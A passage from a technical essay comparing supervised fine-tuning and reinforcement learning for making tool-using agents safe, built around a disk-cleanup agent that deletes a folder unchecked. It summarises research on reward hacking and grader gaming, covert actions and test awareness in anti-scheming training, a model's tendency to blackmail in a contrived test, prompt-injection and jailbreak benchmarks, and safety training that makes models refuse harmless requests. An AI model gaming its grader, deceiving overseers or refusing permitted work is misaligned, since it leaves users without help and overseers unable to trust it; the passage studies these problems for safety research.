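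These weights could be a problem for safety, though, because a large divergence can mean that the teacher is confused or that the student is doing something dangerous. If the disk agent differs from its teacher in only one command within a 100-token turn, the gap of 4.09 from the worked example adds just 0.04 to the average and hardly affects the weight. But if the agent spends the whole turn arguing that "old-runs" is unimportant, the average divergence rises, and the turn counts for less because the agent differs so much from its teacher. The teacher's uncertainty could help separate the two cases, since a teacher that assigns high probability to listing the folder is not confused. Zhong and colleagues measured this uncertainty but based their weights on divergence alone.

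## Reinforcement learning compared with training on correction traces

Reinforcement learning needs a grader to score the agent's runs, but not a teacher. A less demanding alternative is to keep SFT but put mistakes back into the data, so each record contains an error followed by its repair. A correction trace could show the disk agent what to do after it deletes "old-runs", which an ordinary edited record can't.

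### Two ways in which correction traces failed

The standard comparison comes from Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt competition math problems twice. Before the second attempt, they told the model that its first answer might have an error, without saying whether it did.

They built two kinds of SFT data from the model's own attempts. STaR keeps traces in which the model fixed a wrong answer, while Pair-SFT joins a wrong answer to a right one from another attempt. They also tried adding pairs of right answers, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The last row of the table shows SCoRe, their reinforcement learning method.

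| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with pairs of right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

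One cause of failure was collapse, in which the fine-tuned models often repeated their first answer with few or no changes. The other was that the mistakes in the data differed from the model's own. During training, the Pair-SFT model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers, but worse at correcting answers it had just written.

The same thing happened with code. Pair-SFT repaired 59.8% of broken programs written by another model, and SCoRe repaired 60.6%, so this fixed-prefix test showed almost no difference between them. But when the models wrote the first program themselves, accuracy fell by 1.8 points from the first attempt to the second with Pair-SFT and rose by 12.2 points with SCoRe.

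### How SCoRe rewards a correction

Training on the model's own attempts removes the mismatch, but the collapse still happens. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved both attempts, but the second remained about as good as the first. The model had learned to give its best answer on the first attempt and then keep it, which earns as much reward on the training problems as learning to correct.

SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, y₂, and penalizes the model for changing how it makes the first. For a problem x, it maximizes the average of

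r(y₂) − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) )

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, π₀ is the original model, and β is large. Since the first attempt can hardly change, the model has to earn its reward by correcting.

The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α · (r(y₂) − r(y₁)), where α is ideally above 1. With α = 2, the total reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

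On the 500 test problems, SCoRe corrected 29 wrong answers and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones, while Pair-SFT corrected 27 and changed 18 right answers to wrong ones. So SCoRe's larger gain between attempts came mostly from leaving right answers alone, although it also had fewer wrong answers to fix. Without the first stage, the gain fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6. Each drop is about ten problems, so these are only rough estimates of how much each part helps.

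### Later tests of self-correction

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether better artificial mistakes could fix the mismatch. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the worked solutions, they inserted wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They excluded the wrong steps from the loss.

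To check that the inserted multiplication errors were realistic, they sampled real errors and found that at least 95% turned up among 10,000 draws from their error generator. Even so, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of inserted multiplication errors but only 40% of real ones, which came from a copy trained on clean solutions. On Sudoku, it recognized 94% of inserted errors and 8% of real ones.

Covering the right errors is therefore not enough, probably because a model makes errors where they look convincing, while inserted errors often look out of place. If an editor inserts a deletion into an otherwise careful disk record, the agent may learn to notice that deletion, but not one it makes after wrongly concluding that the folder is a cache.

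SFT can help a little when it starts from real failures. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) took the first half of each of a reasoning model's failed math solutions, had the model continue from there, and trained it on the continuations that reached the right answer. The first half stayed in the context, but the loss covered only the continuation. Compared with training on the same number of solutions that were correct from the start, this raised the average score over seven benchmarks by about 1.4 points for both a 7-billion and a 14-billion-parameter model. Some of the first halves may not have contained an error yet, so part of the gain could come from practice on harder problems.

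For agents, a fixed set of corrections also goes out of date as the agent stops making its old errors and starts making new ones. In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) create the corrections during reinforcement learning instead. When a tool call fails, a second model writes a realistic error message, and the agent makes several new attempts from that point. The trainer uses the latest failures first. This method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the multi-turn tasks of the tool-use benchmark BFCL v4 from 42.75% to 46.75%, and its error recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points. But the disk agent's successful deletion would produce no error message, so it would not trigger a correction.

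A November 2026 study by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, suggests that reinforcement learning teaches agents to recover from mistakes more than to avoid them. They gave Qwen3-4B the same histories before and after training, sampled 16 actions each time, and compared the actions' average quality. They did this for a coding task and for FrozenLake, a game of finding a path across a grid.

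| | Coding | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Histories where the trained model acted better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, right after an inserted error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Tasks completed after an inserted error, before training | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Tasks completed after an inserted error, after training | 38.5% | 51.3% |

During training on the coding task, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.33, but the average quality of single steps fell by 0.10. Zhu and colleagues warn that this pattern is dangerous when actions can't be undone. In terms of the DAgger bound, training made mistakes easier to recover from but no less frequent. The experiment measured skill rather than safety, and it compared the trained model with the same model before training rather than with an SFT model.

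Rewarding each step can help. On FrozenLake, where the researchers could calculate the exact value of every move, this made the agent more reliable when it had few turns. Exact values are seldom available for real tasks, but a test that detects when an agent deletes something without checking first might be precise enough to use instead.

### Does reinforcement learning generalize better?

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They used each method to train Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on one version of a task, then tested it on another. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions, then had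 to use "left" and "right" in the test. Both methods started from the same checkpoint and used the same amount of computation.

| Task under the new rule | Shared start | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

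The navigation figures are accuracies per step. Before the extra SFT, the model could navigate well, so the drop to 1.3% is a failure to follow the new instructions. Practice with feedback also seems to have mattered. In the text card game, reinforcement learning improved results under the new rule by 6.0 points when the model had up to ten attempts per problem, with a checker responding after each, and by 0.5 points when it had only one.

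Two later studies dispute that the weakness lies in SFT itself. According to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), models keep applying the training rule because every training prompt contains the same instructions. SFT with varied instructions and step-by-step reasoning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's tests, which included arithmetic problems and the puzzle game Sokoban.

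Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data. In their setup, reinforcement learning used eight attempts per math problem, while SFT normally uses one correct solution. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one solution per problem did worse. SFT nearly matched reinforcement learning when it used as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, and matched it when another 98,000 incorrect solutions were added. The larger datasets contained more of the rare solution methods, which the trained models then used on other subjects.

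SFT did best, and beat reinforcement learning, when 90% of its data came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger model. Getting that data required running reinforcement learning first, so SFT did not remove the need for it. Formatting may also explain some of the gaps in the smaller experiments. After SFT on the stronger model's solutions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, far below chance on a test with up to ten options.

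These results suggest varying the instructions, tool names and kinds of safe action in edited records. For example, if the disk agent always asks the user, a developer could add records where it makes a backup or moves the folder to the trash instead.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Safety training is less useful if it makes the agent worse at its job. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning and SFT to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left older abilities almost unchanged, while SFT reduced them, most of all after the mathematics training.

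Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the starting model. Suppose the disk agent at turn 6 deletes the folder unchecked 60% of the time, lists its contents 30% of the time and asks the user 10% of the time. If the grader accepts both safe actions, the nearest policy that is always safe keeps them in the same ratio, so it lists 75% of the time and asks 25%. Its KL divergence from the original agent is −log 0.4, or 0.92 nats. If an editor's corrections always ask the user, training on them pulls the agent to a policy 2.30 nats away, although both policies are equally safe. The researchers prove that reinforcement learning converges to the nearest solution under certain conditions. One is that the set of possible policies is convex, which a neural network doesn't guarantee.

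To test the idea, the researchers measured KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy problem with images of digits, whichever training method they used, and 71% with language models. On the chemistry questions, they also tested separately the effects of training on the model's own samples and of using negative examples. Rewarding only the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning, while an offline method with negative examples forgot about as much as SFT.

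However, SFT doesn't necessarily cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the toy problem, it caused less when the training labels were the ones closest to the original model's behavior. When several replacements are equally safe, an editor could therefore choose the one the agent was already most likely to make.

A personal blog post, *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, describes a small experiment that also suggests the source of the data is important. The models had to fix a bug while changing as little code as possible, a skill that matters for agents that tend to overreach. On new kinds of bug, the SFT model made large unnecessary changes, scoring 0.450 compared with 0.063 after reinforcement learning (lower is better). Yet a student that learned from the SFT model by on-policy distillation scored 0.059 and lost slightly less general coding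 ability than its teacher.

Other researchers have found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation was 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a case in which reinforcement learning preserved more of the older abilities than SFT despite a larger divergence. The finding that reinforcement learning forgets less therefore looks more reliable than the explanation that smaller divergence is the reason.

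### Direct comparisons on safety

Few researchers have compared how safely agents behave after each kind of training. The most relevant comparison is a remark by Kutasov and colleagues, who mostly used SFT to train Claude on honeypots because it made experiments faster. They report "similar effects" from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but give no figures. On single questions, *Beyond SFT* reports that reinforcement learning made reasoning models safer than SFT on STAR-1 did in nearly every category of harmful request.

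*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents in sandboxes to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and check with the user before sensitive actions, such as deleting a directory. The trained 7-billion-parameter agent handled 92.5% of the paper's own malicious test cases safely, compared with 60.6% for an agent with a protective prompt. But on InjecAgent, a public benchmark of planted instructions, attacks succeeded 28.3% of the time against the trained agent and 4.0% of the time against the prompted one. The training may have fitted the paper's test cases better than those written by other people.

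There is clearer evidence that safety SFT can make agents worse at using tools. AgentAlign's developers found little loss of ability on harmless tasks, but *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found large losses on tests that check whether each tool call has the right effect. After SFT on AgentAlign's data, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 64% to 17% on multi-turn tool use and from 86% to 65% on API-Bank, another tool-use test. These losses are a reason to try reinforcement learning, but nobody seems to have trained the same agent for safety with each method and measured both its harm and its usefulness over full runs.

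### Safe actions that the agent never tries

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the agent does. Suppose the only acceptable action at turn 6 is to ask the user, the agent asks once in 10,000 runs, and the trainer samples 16 runs per task. The chance that at least one of them contains the question is

1 − 0.9999¹⁶ ≈ 0.16%

In the other 99.84% of cases, all 16 runs receive the same low reward. GRPO scores each run as (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation), with a tiny constant added to the denominator, so equal rewards make every score zero and the agent learns nothing. If one run contains the question, it scores about 3.9 and the others −0.26 each, which is a strong signal. The difficulty is finding the safe action. The trainer needs about 6,900 runs for an even chance of seeing it at least once, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

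SFT doesn't have this problem. Let p be the probability that the agent asks, and suppose that one logit controls it. A plain reward gradient raises that logit in proportion to p(1 − p), while training on an edited record raises it in proportion to 1 − p, which is 10,000 times as much when p is 0.0001. This is the best argument for rewritten demonstrations, and one reason developers often use SFT before reinforcement learning.

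The example holds only if there is a single acceptable action. If the grader also accepts listing the folder, and the agent does that in 10% of runs, 81% of groups will contain at least one safe run.

Sometimes the model lacks an ability altogether. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested models that reasoned poorly in Korean, using math problems they had first answered incorrectly. Reinforcement learning did not teach the models to correct themselves in Korean.

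Adding expert answers to reinforcement learning can supply the missing actions, but having the student reword those answers is risky. In *SuperRL* (2025), the model rewrote expert answers in its own words, and each rewrite received the expert's reward. This brought no improvement because the rewrites often changed the meaning. A disk agent might similarly drop the check when rewriting a careful turn and still receive full reward.

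### Learning to satisfy the grader

The agent can also find ways to earn reward without doing what the developer wanted, as Gemini did when it learned not to correct itself. If the disk agent's grader accepts any deletion that follows a listing, the agent can list every folder and ignore what it sees. If the grader checks only that valuable files survive, the agent can refuse to delete anything. Rewarding free space as well might teach it to move files to a disk that the grader doesn't measure.

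Rewards for recovery need care because they can favor making a mistake and then fixing it. With SCoRe's bonus and α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more than two right answers. Gemini's first attempts improved, so it did not exploit this. But an agent that earns a bonus for restoring lost files could learn to delete files it can restore.

Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their safety methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. They regard finding rewards that agree with Claude's constitution as a separate, unsolved problem.

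### Prompts that the training leaves out

On-policy data match the agent's behavior only on the prompts used in training. In 2025, Anthropic reported on models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and had become misaligned more broadly. Safety training with chat-style prompts made them behave well in chat, but they remained misaligned in agentic tasks.

Kutasov and colleagues found a similar gap in the safety training of the Claude 4 models, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think that in unfamiliar agentic scenarios, the models relied on what they had learned about how AIs behave from ordinary text, including science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

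They then made a small change to the training prompts, keeping the user's message but adding tool definitions and more varied, complex system prompts. In the original environments, a user made a harmful request or attempted a jailbreak, usually with a short system prompt or none. The added tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was still always present. The model's honeypot scores improved somewhat faster during reinforcement learning when the new environments were mixed with the originals.

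The post describes the reduction in misalignment as substantial in its introduction, but as small but significant in its results section. The experiment changed the tool definitions and the system prompts together, so it doesn't show how much the unused tools contributed. A run that added only the tools would show this. None of these environments let the model act over several turns, so they gave it no practice at dealing with the results of its own earlier actions.

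## Safe demonstrations as a warm start for reinforcement learning

Developers often combine the two methods by fine-tuning an agent on demonstrations, a stage called a warm start, and then running reinforcement learning. With this combination, rewritten demonstrations don't have to make the agent safe by themselves. The edited disk records, for example, only have to make it check folders often enough for a grader to reward the checks.

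### What the demonstrations supply

An agent that asks the user once in 10,000 runs will almost never do so in a batch of 16. If SFT raises the rate to 5%, the agent will ask at least once in 56% of batches, and reinforcement learning can then reinforce that behavior.

This head start can be large for reasoning models. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions began reinforcement learning with a training reward above 80%. Llama-3.1-8B began at about 60%, while two methods that mix expert solutions into reinforcement learning never raised its reward above 30% in 500 steps. Reinforcement learning also removed some of the wordiness Qwen had picked up from DeepSeek-R1, shortening its answers from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700. It may also remove some of the editor's style that a model picks up from rewritten demonstrations.

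The demonstrations can also be imperfect. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar et al., 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on about 3,600 of DeepSeek-R1's answers to harmful requests, without requiring every answer to be safe. The fine-tuning was meant to teach the model to reason about safety, and reinforcement learning would then reward good conclusions. Similarly, a mistake that an editor misses in a record does less damage if the grader catches it later, but a grader with the same blind spots as the editor won't catch it.

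A warm start may not need to show any dangers at all. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, fine-tuned agents on successful runs in simulated environments without attackers, to teach them to use tools and format their actions correctly. Only then did they plant malicious instructions in the environments and run reinforcement learning with the reward

R = R_task − R_injected

R_task measures how much of the user's task the agent completed, and R_injected measures how much of the attacker's. An agent earns 1 if it does only what the user asked, and 0 if it does nothing or completes both tasks. The warm start matters here because an agent that can't use its tools has little chance of earning the full reward.

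Starting with SFT isn't always necessary, though. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained a language model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning directly to its early checkpoints. This often matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Their tests measured reasoning, where a model may already find the right answer sometimes. The case for demonstrations is stronger when the agent almost never takes the safe action.

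### When the warm start goes too far

GRPO needs the attempts at a task to earn different rewards. If each attempt earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the average variance of the rewards in a group of g attempts is

p(1 − p) · (g − 1)/g

With eight attempts, this is 0.22 when half of them succeed and 0.009 when either 1% or 99% do. Training too long on demonstrations can make a model's attempts so similar that nearly all succeed or nearly all fail.

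In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes over the data, then ran GRPO from each checkpoint. The best pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct, fell from 0.806 after the shortest fine-tuning to 0.481 after the longest. Models that scored higher before reinforcement learning tended to score lower after it. A larger DeepSeek model didn't show this reversal. *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* also reports that the checkpoint with the best score is often not the best starting point, and attributes this to the model drifting too far from the original.

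Training a model on its own text doesn't necessarily keep its choice of tokens from narrowing. In *POPE* (2026), researchers gave a model the opening of an expert solution to each hard problem and trained it on its own correct continuations. Its choice of tokens still narrowed, and during reinforcement learning it solved fewer hard problems than a model without this warm start.

Kim and colleagues found a similar effect on safety. They compared three passes over the data with six passes at more than three times the learning rate. After reinforcement learning, the more heavily fine-tuned models had a narrower and generally worse range of trade-offs between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. This is a reason to stop fine-tuning the disk agent early and to vary the edits. If every record ends in the same question to the user, the agent may never try listing a folder's contents,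 which would often make the question unnecessary.

The most obvious bad habit is refusing everything. When Kim and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on harmful requests alone, the reward quickly stopped rising, the answers became very short, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. They fixed this by adding harmless and ambiguous requests to the training data, with a separate reward for helpfulness.

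But if the warm start consists mostly of refusals, the agent may attempt harmless tasks too rarely for the helpfulness reward to have any effect. Safety training can leave agents poorly prepared for further learning. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, the SFT that badly damaged Qwen3-4B's tool use also raised its rate of safe behavior at the start of a session from 44.1% to 91.4% on one benchmark. A developer who looked only at the safety score would mistake this model for an excellent starting point.

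### A computer-use agent, stage by stage

*Beyond Task Completion* reports scores after each training stage for an agent that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 2,199 ordinary successful runs, 460 runs that avoided a hazard and still finished the task, and 81 refusals. They then ran reinforcement learning on 961 further tasks.

The table shows the share of tasks completed on OSWorld, a general test of computer use, and the share of attacks avoided on OS-BLIND, where harmless instructions lead to harm because of the context. The four partial mixtures all had the same number of fine-tuning steps as the full mixture.

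| Training | OSWorld: tasks completed | OS-BLIND: attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| SFT on all three kinds of run | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |
| SFT on ordinary runs only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| SFT on ordinary and hazard-avoiding runs | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| SFT on ordinary runs and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| SFT on ordinary runs and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |

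Almost all the safety improvement came from the demonstrations, particularly the refusals, which made up only 3% of them. Qwen3.7-Plus, which supplied the ordinary runs, avoided just 5% of attacks. The student could become much safer than the model it mostly imitated because the researchers selected the refusals by hand.

The 460 hazard-avoiding runs are closer to what the disk agent needs, but they did much less for the safety score. One reason may be that OS-BLIND counts an attack as avoided if the harm doesn't happen, whether the agent worked around the danger, refused or failed. A disk agent that stops at the first large folder would do well on such a test without freeing any space. The hazard-avoiding runs did help the agent remain useful, since replacing them with more refusals lowered its OSWorld score by 6.5 points.

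The paper also defines a reward that multiplies task completion by safety, but the reinforcement learning stage used only ordinary tasks and rewarded only their completion. The experiment shows that safety learned from demonstrations can survive some training for ability, but it doesn't test whether reinforcement learning with a safety reward would have improved on 66.3%.

OpenAI and Apollo Research used both stages for safety in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They first fine-tuned models on reasoning about a written specification that forbids covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or sabotaging a task, and then applied reinforcement learning. The share of tests in which the models took covert actions fell after training from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. These figures cover the two stages together,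 so they don't show how much each contributed. The trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the drop.

### Whether early safety lasts

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how a good start can influence later training, and how it can fail. In the model, an agent chooses among a few actions with probabilities πᵢ and rewards rᵢ. Each update changes the logit of action i in proportion to

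πᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward. Between two actions with equal rewards, the one that starts out likelier gets larger updates and pulls further ahead.

Suppose the grader gives the disk agent a reward of 1 for freeing enough space and considers nothing else. Working carefully succeeds 80% of the time, while deleting large folders without checking them always succeeds. After a warm start, the agent works carefully in 30% of runs, deletes without checking in 5%, and achieves nothing in the rest, so the average reward is 0.29. Each behavior's update is its frequency times the difference between its own average reward and 0.29. This gives 0.3 · 0.51 = 0.153 for careful work and 0.05 · 0.71 = 0.036 for unchecked deletion. Training therefore reinforces careful work more than four times as strongly, although it earns less reward per run.

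This advantage doesn't last. Once the agent works carefully in 90% of runs and deletes without checking in the other 10%, the average reward is 0.82. Careful work earns less than that, so it becomes rarer and unchecked deletion becomes more common. With enough training, the agent in this model always ends up choosing the action with the highest reward. A warm start can determine which of several equally rewarded strategies the agent learns, but it can only delay a strategy that earns a higher reward.

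Geodesic, a research group that studies such starting points, offers this as an aid to intuition and does not prove that large models behave the same way. Geodesic thinks researchers have not yet seriously tested how much a good start can protect a model during training for ability. The available experiments differ mainly in how strongly the later training pushes the model away from its earlier safe behavior.

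Kutasov and colleagues chose later training that pulled in the same direction. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model and ran reinforcement learning on each in environments that reward harmlessness:

- One had only SFT on general data, mostly harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding.
- One first trained on documents about Claude's constitution, then had the same general SFT.
- One trained on the documents, then on high-quality demonstrations of harmless behavior.
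- One trained on the documents, then on answers to users' questions about Claude's values and beliefs.

The three versions with extra training started out better aligned and kept their advantage throughout reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the early training and the reinforcement learning strengthened each other's effects. The result supports preparing a model before reinforcement learning. But all three versions had trained on the documents, so it doesn't establish that demonstrations alone would give a lasting advantage. It also doesn't show what happens when the grader rewards harmful shortcuts.

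Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested whether safety training lasts when agents are later trained to be more helpful. The agents worked on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. In one task, which is nearly the same as our running example, a user whose disk is almost full asks the agent to delete as much as possible. Plaut collected complete runs by 27 models and used them to train four open models with direct preference optimization (DPO), first to prefer safer runs and then to prefer more helpful ones. Plaut tested the trained models on tasks that were not in the training data.

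Plaut measures how much of the safety lasts as

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

where S is the safety score after both stages, after helpfulness training alone, or after safety training alone. Persistence averaged 84%, and ranged from 64% to 105% across models and settings. When Plaut reversed the order, only 4–11% of the gain in helpfulness survived the safety training.

These were free-running tests, and one of the four models, Mistral NeMo, hadn't produced any of the training runs. So preferences learned from other models' runs can carry over to an agent's own behavior. Unlike SFT on edited records, however, DPO also trains on the worse run in each pair. The lopsided result might only mean that the helpfulness training was weak, which Plaut doesn't rule out. No agent learned to be both very safe and very helpful, even when trained for both at once. Many of the training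 runs showed how to gather information and then act safely, but agents that gained more safety tended to lose more helpfulness.

Later training can also undo safety. According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), models that had learned to turn harmful requests into harmless search queries gradually lost this habit when reinforcement learning taught them to answer questions by searching. This happened in two model families and at four model sizes. The researchers found a direction in the models' internal activations associated with harmful searches. Penalizing movement in that direction during training restored the original level of safety without reducing accuracy, and took only 0.3% more computation. This suggests that developers should keep some safety signal during later training instead of relying on the warm start to last.

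### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning for safety might be unnecessary if good demonstrations supply most of the safety and it lasts. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a 2026 Google DeepMind post, gives some support for this. The researchers applied only the SFT stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models. The tests included agents under pressure to break rules, ethical dilemmas, harmful and harmless requests, and a coding task in which an agent could cheat a timing script. The researchers also examined responses to 50,000 real user prompts. On most measures, the SFT-only models scored much like the released ones.

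The researchers don't extend the finding to other companies' models, and they warn that it may change in later versions of Gemini. They credit pretraining and SFT together because they didn't test a model with neither SFT nor reinforcement learning. One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may just be weak. The scores would also be similar if the later training mostly targeted ability and left safety alone. In that case, the result is better evidence that early safety lasts than that reinforcement learning can't improve it. Undesirable traits would last in the same way.

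The source of the SFT data also matters. Another reader asked whether "SFT" included training on a model's own answers under a special system prompt, and the post doesn't specify this. If some of the data came from an earlier Gemini model that had been through reinforcement learning, the SFT-only models could have inherited the effects of that training.

The same Google DeepMind team's next post, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, shows that such inheritance happens. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from another model's training set. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the trained model showed two of the Gemini models' quirks, a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test and doubts that the year was really 2026. It mostly did not show them when trained on the prompts' original answers, which other models had written. The researchers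 add that a behavior is easier to pass on once a teacher has acquired it, for example through reinforcement learning.

They also tried to remove the blackmail by changing only the 540 examples with role-play prompts. Deleting these examples had almost no effect, but replacing Gemini's answers with the other models' answers removed the behavior. This is encouraging for rewritten demonstrations because it suggests that a good replacement can teach a model something that deleting the bad example can't. However, the replacements were complete answers by other models, not repairs of single steps.

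Several studies that rewarded safety directly did find a benefit from adding reinforcement learning after SFT. In *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025), which studied models that read images, SFT alone raised the average rate of safe answers under three kinds of jailbreak from 43.9% to 90.2%, and reinforcement learning alone raised it to 81.6%. On the hardest of the three, reinforcement learning alone reached 59.5%, SFT alone 90.5%, and the two together 97.0%. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), which also studied models that read images, used SFT, then DPO, then GRPO. Preference training with DPO added 4–5 points to the average safety score, and on-policy training with GRPO added another 9–14.

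Kim and colleagues made the fairest comparison. They started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used the same prompts and a similar amount of computation for either more SFT or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave the better balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Against an attacker that kept revising its prompts, 94% of answers were safe after reinforcement learning and 73% after more SFT, counting only answers in which the model had finished its reasoning properly. Changing the share of harmful prompts also had little effect on the SFT models, so developers couldn't easily make them more or less cautious.

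Those three studies tested chat or image questions, not long agent runs. In FATE, the self-repair method for agents by Yin and colleagues, the later stage added only a little. Mou and colleagues report larger gains across both stages combined, on tasks that average about 15 steps. For Qwen3-8B, the rate of successful attacks fell from 36.1% to 18.1% on their own benchmark and from 29.2% to 18.3% on AgentDojo, while the agent completed more of its users' tasks on both. On their benchmark, Qwen3-4B completed 70.7% of tasks, up from 38.2%, but the rate of successful attacks fell only from 25.1% to 22.8%.

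The demonstrations in that study contained no attacks, so only reinforcement learning could directly teach the agents to resist them. Better tool use may have helped too, since an agent that knows how to finish its own task has less reason to follow an attacker's instructions. The disk agent could similarly be fine-tuned briefly on varied edited records, then trained with reinforcement learning to clean up sandboxed disks, with a reward for freeing space and a penalty for deleting files it should have kept.
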